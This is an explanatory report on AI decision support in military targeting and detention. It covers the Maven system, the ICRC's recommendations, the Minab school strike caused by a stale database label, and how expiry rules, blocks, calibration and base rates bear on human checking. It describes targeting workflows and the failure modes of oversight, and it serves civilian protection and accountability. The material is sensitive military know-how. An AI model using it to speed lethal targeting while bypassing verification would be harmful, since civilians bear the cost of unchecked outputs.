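# Design and cross-checking requirements for AI decision support in targeting and detention

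## What these systems do and who must decide

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to turn data into analyses, predictions or recommendations for a human who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems for supply and maintenance, and also to help decide whom or what to attack and whom to detain, decisions that can deprive people of life or liberty. The data may come from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted radio traffic, mobile phones or social media. A system's output is whatever it produces, such as a label, score, ranked list, summary or recommended action. A user is anyone who relies on that output in a decision, including analysts, commanders and members of detention review boards.

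Software for military decisions is much older than AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A person wrote the formula, the same input always gives the same result, and a navigator can check the answer by hand. Machine-learning systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and how they get from input to output is often hard to follow. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word "support" because it is the usual term in the debate, but they warn that using it presumes the software helps, which needs to be established case by case.

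### From a drone's camera to a commander

Suppose a drone passes at night over a row of warehouses at the edge of a town. An object-detection model draws a box around a long vehicle and labels it "rocket launcher" with a confidence score of 0.83, the model's own estimate of how likely the label is to be right. Fusion software adds the vehicle to a digital map that already shows a radio transmission from 400 metres away and a two-year-old database entry listing one of the warehouses as an ammunition store. Another component ranks the vehicle fourth in importance among the night's sixty finds. A language model then writes the summary: "Launcher at known ammunition store, enemy radio nearby, no civilians observed."

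People do the work from there. An analyst opens the entry and looks at the footage. A second team vets the target by reviewing whether the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate. A weapons specialist proposes a munition, a lawyer advises, and the commander approves, refuses or asks for more. This sequence simplifies the US process that Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) takes from the journalist Shashank Joshi. In that account, a commander requests options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail, and planners and operations staff turn the result into a war plan and then into orders for units.

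The summary the commander reads is less detailed than the drone's recording. It says "launcher" but omits the 0.83. "Known" is based on a two-year-old entry. "No civilians observed" may mean that the warehouses were empty, or that the drone was overhead for four minutes in the dark. The recommendation may still be correct, but the commander cannot distinguish these possibilities from the summary alone, so somebody has to check the earlier steps in the chain.

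### From a personal file to a detention board

The other invented case begins at a checkpoint, where soldiers stop a man and take his fingerprints and his phone. Software links the phone to eleven calls with a known bomb-maker, finds a money transfer from abroad and adds an informant's report from the year before. A scoring model compares this pattern with the records of people detained earlier and returns 71 out of 100 for "security threat". A language model condenses the ninety-page file to one page, with the score at the top. A board of three officers must then decide whether to intern him, which means detaining him for security reasons, without criminal charge, in connection with the armed conflict. He may be a mechanic who repairs the bomb-maker's car, and the money may have come from a cousin, but the board might not learn this unless someone asks him.

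The two cases contain four functions, and each fails differently. Detection identifies what is in a picture, so a trained analyst can often check it by looking at the same picture. Fusion only combines records, and its typical fault is that an old or misplaced record looks as reliable on the map as a fresh one. When a language model summarises or ranks, the danger is that it leaves something out, because a reader cannot tell from the summary that anything is missing.

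Scoring people is the hardest of the four to check, because a photograph can't show what somebody intends. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, and finds that the latter lack accurate models and directly observed data. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* raises a similar concern. It comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated through the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict. It describes systems that combine sensor, communications, social-media and biometric data to determine one person's status and "targetability", and compares them with the risk scores that civilian courts use for bail and sentencing.

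### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US military, combines three of these functions. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect and track objects and people in images from drones and satellites. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work. Palantir then built the interface, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others supplied detection models.

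Those models struggled at first. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, recalls in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft at one point cut the task down to two classes, people and vehicles, because anything finer was too hard; an object could be as small as three pixels. The Pentagon had wanted to tell men, women and children apart, which a single "person" class cannot do. Manson adds that this early case does not represent the present models. She says they improved markedly after 2022, when the United States began to pass the locations of Russian equipment to Ukraine. In one instance, Ukrainian forces hit a suspected mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had pointed it out.

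Fusion has since become Maven's core function. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it replaces "eight or nine systems" and that a commander can identify a target, choose how to strike it and initiate the strike from the same screen. Defense One summarizes Maven's tasks as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards.

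The language model, Anthropic's Claude, was added last, in late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. Klare writes that users of the combined system can call up target lists by category (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One, again relying on Joshi, reports that Claude does not itself recommend targets and mainly helps to coordinate the other modules, as a kind of simplified control panel. The accounts are compatible if other modules do the ranking and Claude only passes on the request, but both are second-hand. The Pentagon has barred Anthropic in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others for the same role, so the language model is evidently replaceable. Neither account describes Maven giving individual people a threat score.

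These systems appeal to armed forces because they are fast. According to a July 2026 paper from CSET, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 involved AI-assisted targeting on a much larger scale. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days. It is unclear how much Maven contributed to this pace. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that advanced AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds, but DefenseScoop points out that he did not name any, and Manson says that AI alone does not account for the pace. It is also unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on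 a girls' school in Minab that killed more than 170 people on the first day of the war.

In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a permanent "program of record", with its own budget line, by the end of September (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). By that March, Maven had more than 25,000 accounts across every US regional command, and the ceiling of Palantir's contract had risen from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

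NATO's operational command bought its own version in March 2025, after a procurement of only six months. According to NATO (2026), it reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, with accreditation for the alliance's classified network and support for models from Mistral and Meta. Poland followed in November 2026, according to Adamowski's Defense News article *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). The five-year contract costs about $300 million. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* adds that every branch of the Polish forces will get the software, under the name Saturn.

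The buyers and the maker give similar assurances that humans decide. Cooper said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports Palantir's position that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, and Fakti's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir* reports that operational decisions in Poland stay with authorised military leaders. None of these statements covers what the person approving a strike knew, or could have checked, at the time.

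### What the law asks of the person who decides

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs attacks and the treatment of people in enemy hands. Its rules on attack require judgements about a particular target at a particular time. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A fire engine is a civilian object, whatever score a model gives it. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce the risk to civilians, for instance by keeping a drone overhead for another hour or choosing a smaller munition.

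Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The treaty does not define doubt as a percentage, so a score of 0.83 neither meets nor fails a legal threshold. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

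Internment needs different grounds. In wars between states, the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 allows a party to intern civilians only for serious security reasons that concern the individual. A score of 71 shows that the man resembles people who were detained earlier. The board may look harder at his file because of the score, but it still has to find out what he did or is likely to do.

These duties fall on people because the rules address those who plan an attack, decide on it or carry it out. The ICRC concludes that nobody can transfer this responsibility to a machine, software or an algorithm. Deciding on an attack also requires a value judgement. Software can estimate that a strike on the warehouses would kill four civilians, and some armed forces already compute such estimates, but whether four deaths are excessive depends on what destroying one launcher is worth in that operation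 on that night. A commander must make that judgement and later answer for it, if necessary before a court, which could not try a program.

In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, the ICRC accepts that careful use of AI decision support may give decision-makers a fuller view of the facts and so reduce harm to civilians. It objects to a person launching an attack based on the output alone, acting as a "human rubber stamp". Part of the danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

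### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system gives its output to a human, and nothing happens until that human acts. The distinction does not depend on whether a system uses AI. Some air-defence systems select and attack targets in their autonomous modes with simple rule-based software, while an advanced model that only drafts recommendations is still decision support. The same detection model can serve in both kinds of system. If engineers connected the warehouse model directly to a missile battery, so that any score above 0.8 triggered a launch, they would have an autonomous weapon.

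People disagree about how reassuring this boundary is. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that policymakers have neglected decision support because they presume it preserves human judgement, when it actually shapes the choice before a human sees it. The hypothetical commander sees sixty detections in a set order, but not the vehicles that the detector missed or the ranking left out. This argument does not change the legal boundary, but it does mean that the presence of a human between output and attack is, on its own, poor evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

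The boundary between supporting a decision and making it can also shift once a system is in use. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the Pentagon went from using Maven to propose targets for human review to doing the targeting on the platform itself.

### The ICRC's preliminary recommendations

The annex to the ICRC submission of April 2025 is the most direct attempt to spell out what these duties require of the software and its users. The ICRC made the submission after the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General in December 2024 to collect views on military AI. The annex sets out 16 recommendations on decision-support systems, based on the ICRC's research, discussions with experts and work in armed conflicts. The ICRC calls them preliminary and non-exhaustive. They address developers, meaning everyone who designs or programs such systems,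 and users, including those who order their use. Several address states directly. The recommendations are not themselves binding, although some restate duties that states already have under treaties.

The annex opens with a guiding principle on human control and judgement and sorts the other 15 items under two headings, one for design, development and review and one for use. Across these, the ICRC names eight areas, among others, on which the recommendations focus:

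- human control and judgement
- system design requirements
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation
- legal reviews
- operational constraints on use
- user training
- after-action reviews
- accountability

The annex covers detention as well as attack, which is unusual in a debate that has mostly concerned weapons. Its wording is general throughout, with no numerical limits. For example, users need to cross-check outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence, but the ICRC does not specify how many sources are enough, how independent of each other they must be, or how long the check should take.

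## Checking the data before they reach the user

In the warehouse example, the words "known ammunition store" were based on a two-year-old database entry. Before relying on such an entry, a user needs to know where the information came from, when somebody observed it, who last verified it, and whether any later observation contradicts it. Engineers use "provenance" to mean the origin of data and everything that people and programs have since done to them. Data are current if they still describe the present.

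A record can have several dates, and a screen may show only the latest. Suppose a satellite photographed the warehouses in 2019, an analyst typed "ammunition store" into the database in 2024, and a colleague approved the entry in 2025 after checking the coordinates. "Last updated 2025" is then true but misleading, because the only evidence of ammunition dates from 2019. The verifier's name can also mislead unless the record shows what that person checked. Contradicting observations have to appear with the entry, because few people who read "ammunition store" will search another system for a colleague's remark that a furniture shop has moved in.

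Armed forces mostly collect information about their enemies, so a database may describe a radar station in detail but omit the bakery next to it. Software that draws a map from that database shows the bakery as empty ground. The third of the ICRC's preliminary recommendations, on datasets that represent the civilian environment, addresses this gap. Following it fully would mean giving schools, clinics, water pumps and bakeries their own records, with sources and dates, as is done for radar stations.

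Such records go out of date quickly once fighting starts. Families move from one district to another, schools close or fill with displaced people, and damaged clinics move into warehouses. As a rough model, if a share r of buildings changes use in each period, the share of records still correct after t periods is (1 − r)^t. At an invented rate of 1% a year, about 90% of records are still correct after ten years. If fighting raises the rate to 10% a month, only 73% are correct after three months. To keep no more than 1% of its records out of date, a force would have to renew them once a year in the first case and about every three days in the second. It could estimate the real rate by comparing a random sample of old records with fresh images.

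### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American targeting data still listed it as part of that base.

Outsiders can use satellite images to date the school's separation from the base. In 2013 the two shared one compound; by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, and the walls were blue and pink. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill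 chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, dates the end of construction to 2017 or earlier and describes a 2018 image showing a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a web presence and appeared in Iranian business listings.

At least one American intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran saw that the site had changed and entered a remark in a digital tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official database from which the US military develops targets, and the remark never reached a commander. Bloomberg's June report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, adds that people reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the targeting database. The New York Times had earlier given a slightly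 different version, in which the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

A recent image would have helped. Amnesty International (2026) published one from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the walled-off school, and new gates and two probable new guard positions in the IRGC compound next door. The base was therefore still a military site, and Just Security treats it as a lawful target. The error was that one building had kept the label of the compound around it. This is a reason to keep a separate, dated record for each building.

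The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). According to Bloomberg's sources, the site was entered into Maven with its old classification and appeared among Maven's recommended targets for the first day. The missiles struck during morning lessons. Bloomberg reports that two hit the school building and its grounds, while Just Security reports three. According to Just Security, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. It is unclear whether anyone in the chain of command could have reassessed the target between impacts.

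The number of dead is uncertain too. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. *Do not forget Minab*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, gives 168 as the total for all victims, but also cites a later breakdown by the Minab prosecutor of 156 dead, including 120 pupils. The prosecutor counted 73 boys among those pupils, although most reports describe a girls' school. Amnesty also reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a figure of at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), while Bloomberg most recently reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its own count.

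The reported age of the imagery does not fit well with the usual explanation that the pictures were too old. Bloomberg relays a New York Times report that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. If that figure is right, the imagery dated from early 2019 and should have shown a school, because the fence had been up for about three years and the playground markings were already visible from above. CNN's sources describe much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets as more than ten years old, which would place it before the fence. Both reports can be true if the label came from the older period and later reviewers looked at newer pictures without asking whether the label still fitted. Reviewers would then have lacked the date of the evidence for the label, which they could not learn from the date of the newest image on file.

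### An ageing database and its late successor

Each potential target in the American system has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and military agencies and commands must maintain the intelligence filed under it, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. These entries are stored mainly in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), for which the DIA is responsible. The database dates from the 1980s, and people often have to type in changes by hand. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs, according to Bloomberg's June report.

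MIDB's planned successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the work. Both systems are in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule. A non-public Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. It also states that no single interoperable system for targeting exists. At least two tools that analysts use to comment on imagery have historically not been connected to the authoritative database.

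MIDB feeds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, so a planner who compares the two to check for schools may be checking the database against itself. At Minab, one wrong entry could put the building on the target list and also keep it off the no-strike list. A newer database alone would not have fixed this, because copying a ten-year-old record into modern software does not update it. Straight Arrow News reports that the old intelligence on Iranian targets came from the newer database, MARS, as well as from MIDB.

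People inside the Pentagon already knew that target data could be outdated. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some data on targets in Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. Some intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends at the time to update the system by hand. Starting in 2017, the agencies used new satellite images and other intelligence to update outdated data on several thousand targets in North Korea. Updating the critical ones took more than a year. Planners also reportedly relied on an outdated map for the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

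### What is official and what is not

The US government has said little publicly except that the incident is under investigation and that the United States does not target civilians. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might explain the incident, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Almost everything else known about events inside the US military comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

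Within a week of the strike, the military finished the first two steps of its battle damage assessment, the standard check of what a strike hit and destroyed, and the results pointed to American responsibility. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered the third step, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. One of his sources said that CENTCOM had "locked down" what the investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it. But a US official told him that an independent investigation, run by a general from outside CENTCOM, was supposed to replace the third step, and that its findings needed further work because the failures went back years.

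That general submitted a report in April. By mid-October, officials considered it nearly complete, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold it until after the US midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The report remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the anonymous accounts with it.

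Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day. The mission said that the failure to do everything feasible to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not binding.

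Just Security's legal analysis, which relied on the preliminary inquiry, takes a similar view of the duty but a milder view of the crime. It argues that the law requires target data to be reasonably current, and that using years-old data is hard to defend when the target is a fixed building, the attacker could observe it freely from the air, and commercial satellite images showed the change. But it considers relying on a stale database entry to be well short of intentionally attacking civilians, and suggests that dereliction of duty under US military law is the more realistic charge. On command responsibility, it gives weight to whether anyone had specifically warned the commanders that the building was misclassified. CNN later reported warnings, but they were about the age of the data. Such a warning gives a commander reason to check what the building is, even though it doesn't identify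 the building as a school.

### Ignored alerts or missing ones

The anonymous accounts differ on whether the software warned anyone. Aydogan (2026), relaying CNN's 7 July report for the Anadolu news agency, writes that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts calling for re-verification, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. Two of CNN's three sources said this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. None of the accounts describes the exact alert on the Minab record or shows who saw it.

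Bloomberg's September report points to a different failure. Officials involved in the investigation said some CENTCOM staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that the government's data and the task of spotting faulty intelligence are not its responsibility, and that nothing points to a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

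These two accounts are consistent if the alerts appeared in the targeting platform but were not passed along with the record to Maven, which sits between the intelligence inputs and the later reviews. A senior officer could then have dismissed an alert upstream while someone downstream saw no alert and took that to mean the record was sound. This is a guess that no source has confirmed. If it is right, the downstream screen lacked only a line stating which checks had run on the record, what they found, and who had dismissed the result.

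Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who compile target lists. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor in March that analysts had missed the changes in the imagery and the public traces of the school, or had failed to enter them in the database. Human reviewers would normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could send anything odd to computer-vision software that compares old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did so here. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people.

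That last claim depends on what information the AI receives. Software comparing images from 2013 and 2025 would probably have marked the fence. A system that received only the DIA's label would have passed it on, and Just Security warns that it might also have made the label seem better supported by analysis than it was. The September account of Maven's role carries more weight than Semafor's because it relies on officials with direct knowledge of the investigation. Still, most of the sources have something to protect, whether Palantir's product or the officials' institutions. The accounts agree that the entry was wrong and that nobody corrected it, so those two points are the firmest basis for thinking about design.

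### Expiry dates and linked databases

An expiry date makes a record invalid after a set time unless someone renews it. It should apply to the claim about what a building is used for, since coordinates barely go out of date, and the time should be counted from the last observation that supports the claim. Under that rule, any limit shorter than seven years would have voided the Minab entry before the war. But if a reviewer could renew the entry by pressing "confirm", it might well have survived, because people had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the error. Renewal must require a new image and a written comparison with the old one, because a verification is worth very little if nobody can trace it to an observation of the building. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school had been on "lists of verified targets" (Office of Senator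 Kaine, 2026).

Renewing records takes analysts' time, and the North Korean effort suggests it takes a lot if a force lets thousands of records go out of date and then renews them all at once. Before the attack on Iran, analysts could not update every record. They reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones for later. That order makes sense for protecting a force's own aircraft, since a missile battery that has moved may shoot one down, but it neglects buildings in towns, where an outdated label is most likely to kill civilians. A force that can't renew every record could give each one two priorities, one based on the threat to its own side and one based on the harm to civilians if the label is wrong. It could then keep a site off the first day's target list if the priority for civilian harm is high and the record hasn't been renewed.

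Linking the databases addresses the Minab failure most directly, because the correct information already existed. With a shared identifier, such as the basic encyclopedia number, the 2019 remark could have appeared beside the target entry within minutes. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on it, since the history of later reviews suggests that an analyst might have read it and moved on. A stronger design would mark the entry as "disputed" as soon as an analyst questions its classification, and keep that status until a second analyst resolves the question in writing. If that rule had been in force in 2019, it would very probably have caught the error more than six years before the Minab failure.

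Linking databases has other drawbacks. The delays to MARS show how long it takes to replace old military databases, and classified systems often have separate access rules for good reasons. Analysts would also have to sort through many trivial remarks, and a careless or malicious one could take a real missile depot off the target list for weeks. Links spread errors as well as corrections. If one database copies a mistaken label from another, a user may take the two entries for independent confirmations unless each shows its original source.

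### Making old records harder to approve

Showing a record's age is the easiest option. On the commander's screen, "IRGC naval facility" might become "IRGC naval facility; label from 2013 image; no later confirmation; one open objection". (The 2013 date is illustrative, since the label's exact origin is not public.) Staff who assumed that Maven would catch stale data would have seen that the label was old and unconfirmed. This would probably not have stopped the strike. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers already knew that the information was old. And when much of an opening target list is more than ten years old, a mark for age appears nearly everywhere, and people soon stop noticing it.

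A warning shares this weakness, since the user can dismiss it and continue. A block keeps the target off the strike list by default, until someone renews the record or an authorized, named person writes down why the attack should go ahead without renewal. Harici, another outlet that relays CNN's report, writes that the reported system already required a senior officer's approval before a target could join a strike list. A named person may therefore have approved the Minab target. A block would add a separate decision about the outdated evidence, with a reason that others can read.

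A block that commanders could override with any written reason probably would not have saved the school in Minab. Under the time pressure that CNN and Bloomberg both describe, a commander might have written "operational urgency" once and applied it to several hundred targets, which would have made the block only a slower warning. A stricter block would accept overrides for one target at a time and require current evidence that the object is military. For the Minab building, an officer would have needed a recent image, and the one from December 2025 showed a school, so a strict block would probably have caught the error. This conclusion rests on a single case, known mostly from anonymous sources, and does not measure how much better blocks work than warnings in general.

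A block causes delay. Suppose that 400 of the first 1,000 targets had expired labels and that each comparison and written reason took 15 minutes. The work would take 100 hours, or five hours for twenty qualified people, which is manageable for a planned attack on fixed sites. But troops under fire from a launcher that will move in ten minutes cannot wait 15 minutes for a check. For such cases, a force could allow a brief override based on live sensor data, followed by a full written reason. Without this exception, users will probably work around the block, for example by renewing records in bulk before an operation.

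All these controls catch only records that are old or openly disputed, so they miss a label that is new but wrong. The strike fell on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. A photograph from the day before would have met even a one-day expiry rule, but it would probably have shown an empty schoolyard.

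## Confidence scores and what they leave out

A detection model can mislabel even a fresh photograph, and users often rely on its confidence score to judge how likely that is. In the warehouse example, the model gave the label "rocket launcher" a score of 0.83. The way the model computes this score does not guarantee an 83% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, though most people would read it that way.

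An image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, first computes one raw number for each category. Suppose the list has three entries and the raw numbers are 3.0 for launcher, 1.2 for truck and −0.2 for fire engine. A formula called softmax turns them into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of category i = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw number for category i, and the sum runs over the whole list. The scores come out as 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03. They add up to 1, as probabilities do, but softmax would make any three numbers add up to 1. The list is also closed, so if the vehicle is really a mobile crane, the model still has to divide the total of 1 among launcher, truck and fire engine.

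The scores are often too high. Training adjusts the model to give the correct label of each training image as high a score as possible. Once the model labels nearly all of those images correctly, further training can still push the scores towards 1, even if the model does no better on new images. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which modern neural networks produced poorly calibrated softmax scores, and treats such scores as a rule of thumb at best.

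### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the outputs marked 80% are correct. Nobody can check this on a single output. Testers need many outputs with known answers, which they sort into bins by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

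Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. Suppose analysts check 1,000 detections. In the top bin, 600 detections have an average confidence of 0.95, but only 85% are right. In the middle bin, 300 average 0.75, and 65% are right. The last 100 average 0.55, and 55% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09, so the stated confidence is off by nine percentage points on average.

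A low ECE does not make a system useful. If 2% of a population belong to an armed group, a program that gives every person a score of 2% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish members from non-members. Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to 50 vehicles in the desert and gets all of them right, then gives the same score to 50 vehicles in towns and gets 30 right. The bin looks perfectly calibrated, with 80 correct out of 100, but the score is 20 points too high in towns, where most civilians are.

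Engineers can correct general overconfidence by dividing all the raw numbers by the same constant, which they choose to fit a set of labelled examples. With a constant of 2, the launcher's score falls from 0.83 to 0.62, and the order of the labels stays the same. The correction is reliable only to the extent that the examples match the conditions of use.

An Air Force test shows how far off a confidence score can be when conditions change. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in Defense One's 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program had worked well when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%. If all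 its scores were close to 0.9, its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.65. Simpson blamed the training data. His account is brief, covers one experiment and gives no sample size, but similar changes are routine in war, such as when one aircraft replaces another.

### What "90% accurate" hides

Even an accurate error rate can mislead a user who doesn't know the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the property the system is meant to detect. Suppose a military runs a scoring system on all 1,000,000 adults in a province, and 2% of them belong to an armed group. The system flags 90% of the members and 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 18,000 of the 20,000 members and 49,000 of the 980,000 other adults. Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flags are correct, or about 27%.

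Counting all the correct decisions makes the system look better still. It is right about 949,000 people and therefore "94.9% accurate", but a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The share of flags that are right is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the base rate, d the share of members flagged and f the share of others flagged. With d at 90% and f at 5%, the base rate makes a large difference:

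| Members among adults | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |

Even if the system caught every member, the share of correct flags at a 2% base rate would rise only from 27% to 29%. To make 90% of the flags correct, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.2%. The false-positive rate is also an average, and it may be much higher for some groups of civilians than for others.

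In a war, nobody knows the base rate exactly, because armed groups don't publish membership lists. It also changes with the setting, since soldiers at a checkpoint do not stop people at random. An interface should therefore give a range. In place of "90% accurate", the detention board's screen could show:

> Of every 100 people this system flags in the province, about 27 belong to the armed group and 73 do not. This assumes that 2% of adults are members. If 1% were members, about 15 of the 100 would belong; if 5% were, about 49 would. The error rates come from a March test that included residents of the provincial capital but no rural residents.

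The board could then see that a flag alone is more likely to be wrong than right. The ICRC's recommendation on interfaces would let users understand how a system weights its data and how current the data are, but it does not mention calibration, error rates or base rates. To interpret a single error rate, such as the one reported for the Israeli system Lavender, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of.

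Accuracy in identifying objects also varies with conditions. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are too old to describe current models, but they suggest that a screen should show the accuracy measured under conditions similar to the current ones, or indicate that nobody has measured it.

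### Noise, unfamiliar cases and wrong premises

Part of a model's uncertainty, which researchers call aleatoric, comes from noise in the data. At night, from a great distance, a truck and a launcher may produce the same few grey pixels. More training cannot separate them, but a second look in daylight might. Another part, called epistemic, comes from cases unlike the training data, such as the crane. The picture may be sharp, and the remedy is more examples of cranes or an analyst who recognises one. A score of 0.6 does not show which kind of uncertainty is present, and an unfamiliar object can also score 0.95.

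A confidence score can stay high even when the system relies on a wrong premise. At Minab, a model could have identified the building's outline perfectly and matched it to the database entry for that building, with every score near 1, even though the entry was wrong. The scores would have measured how well the image matched the record. Establishing that the building was used as a school required information from outside the system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, that some targeting experts hope for automated comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to review.

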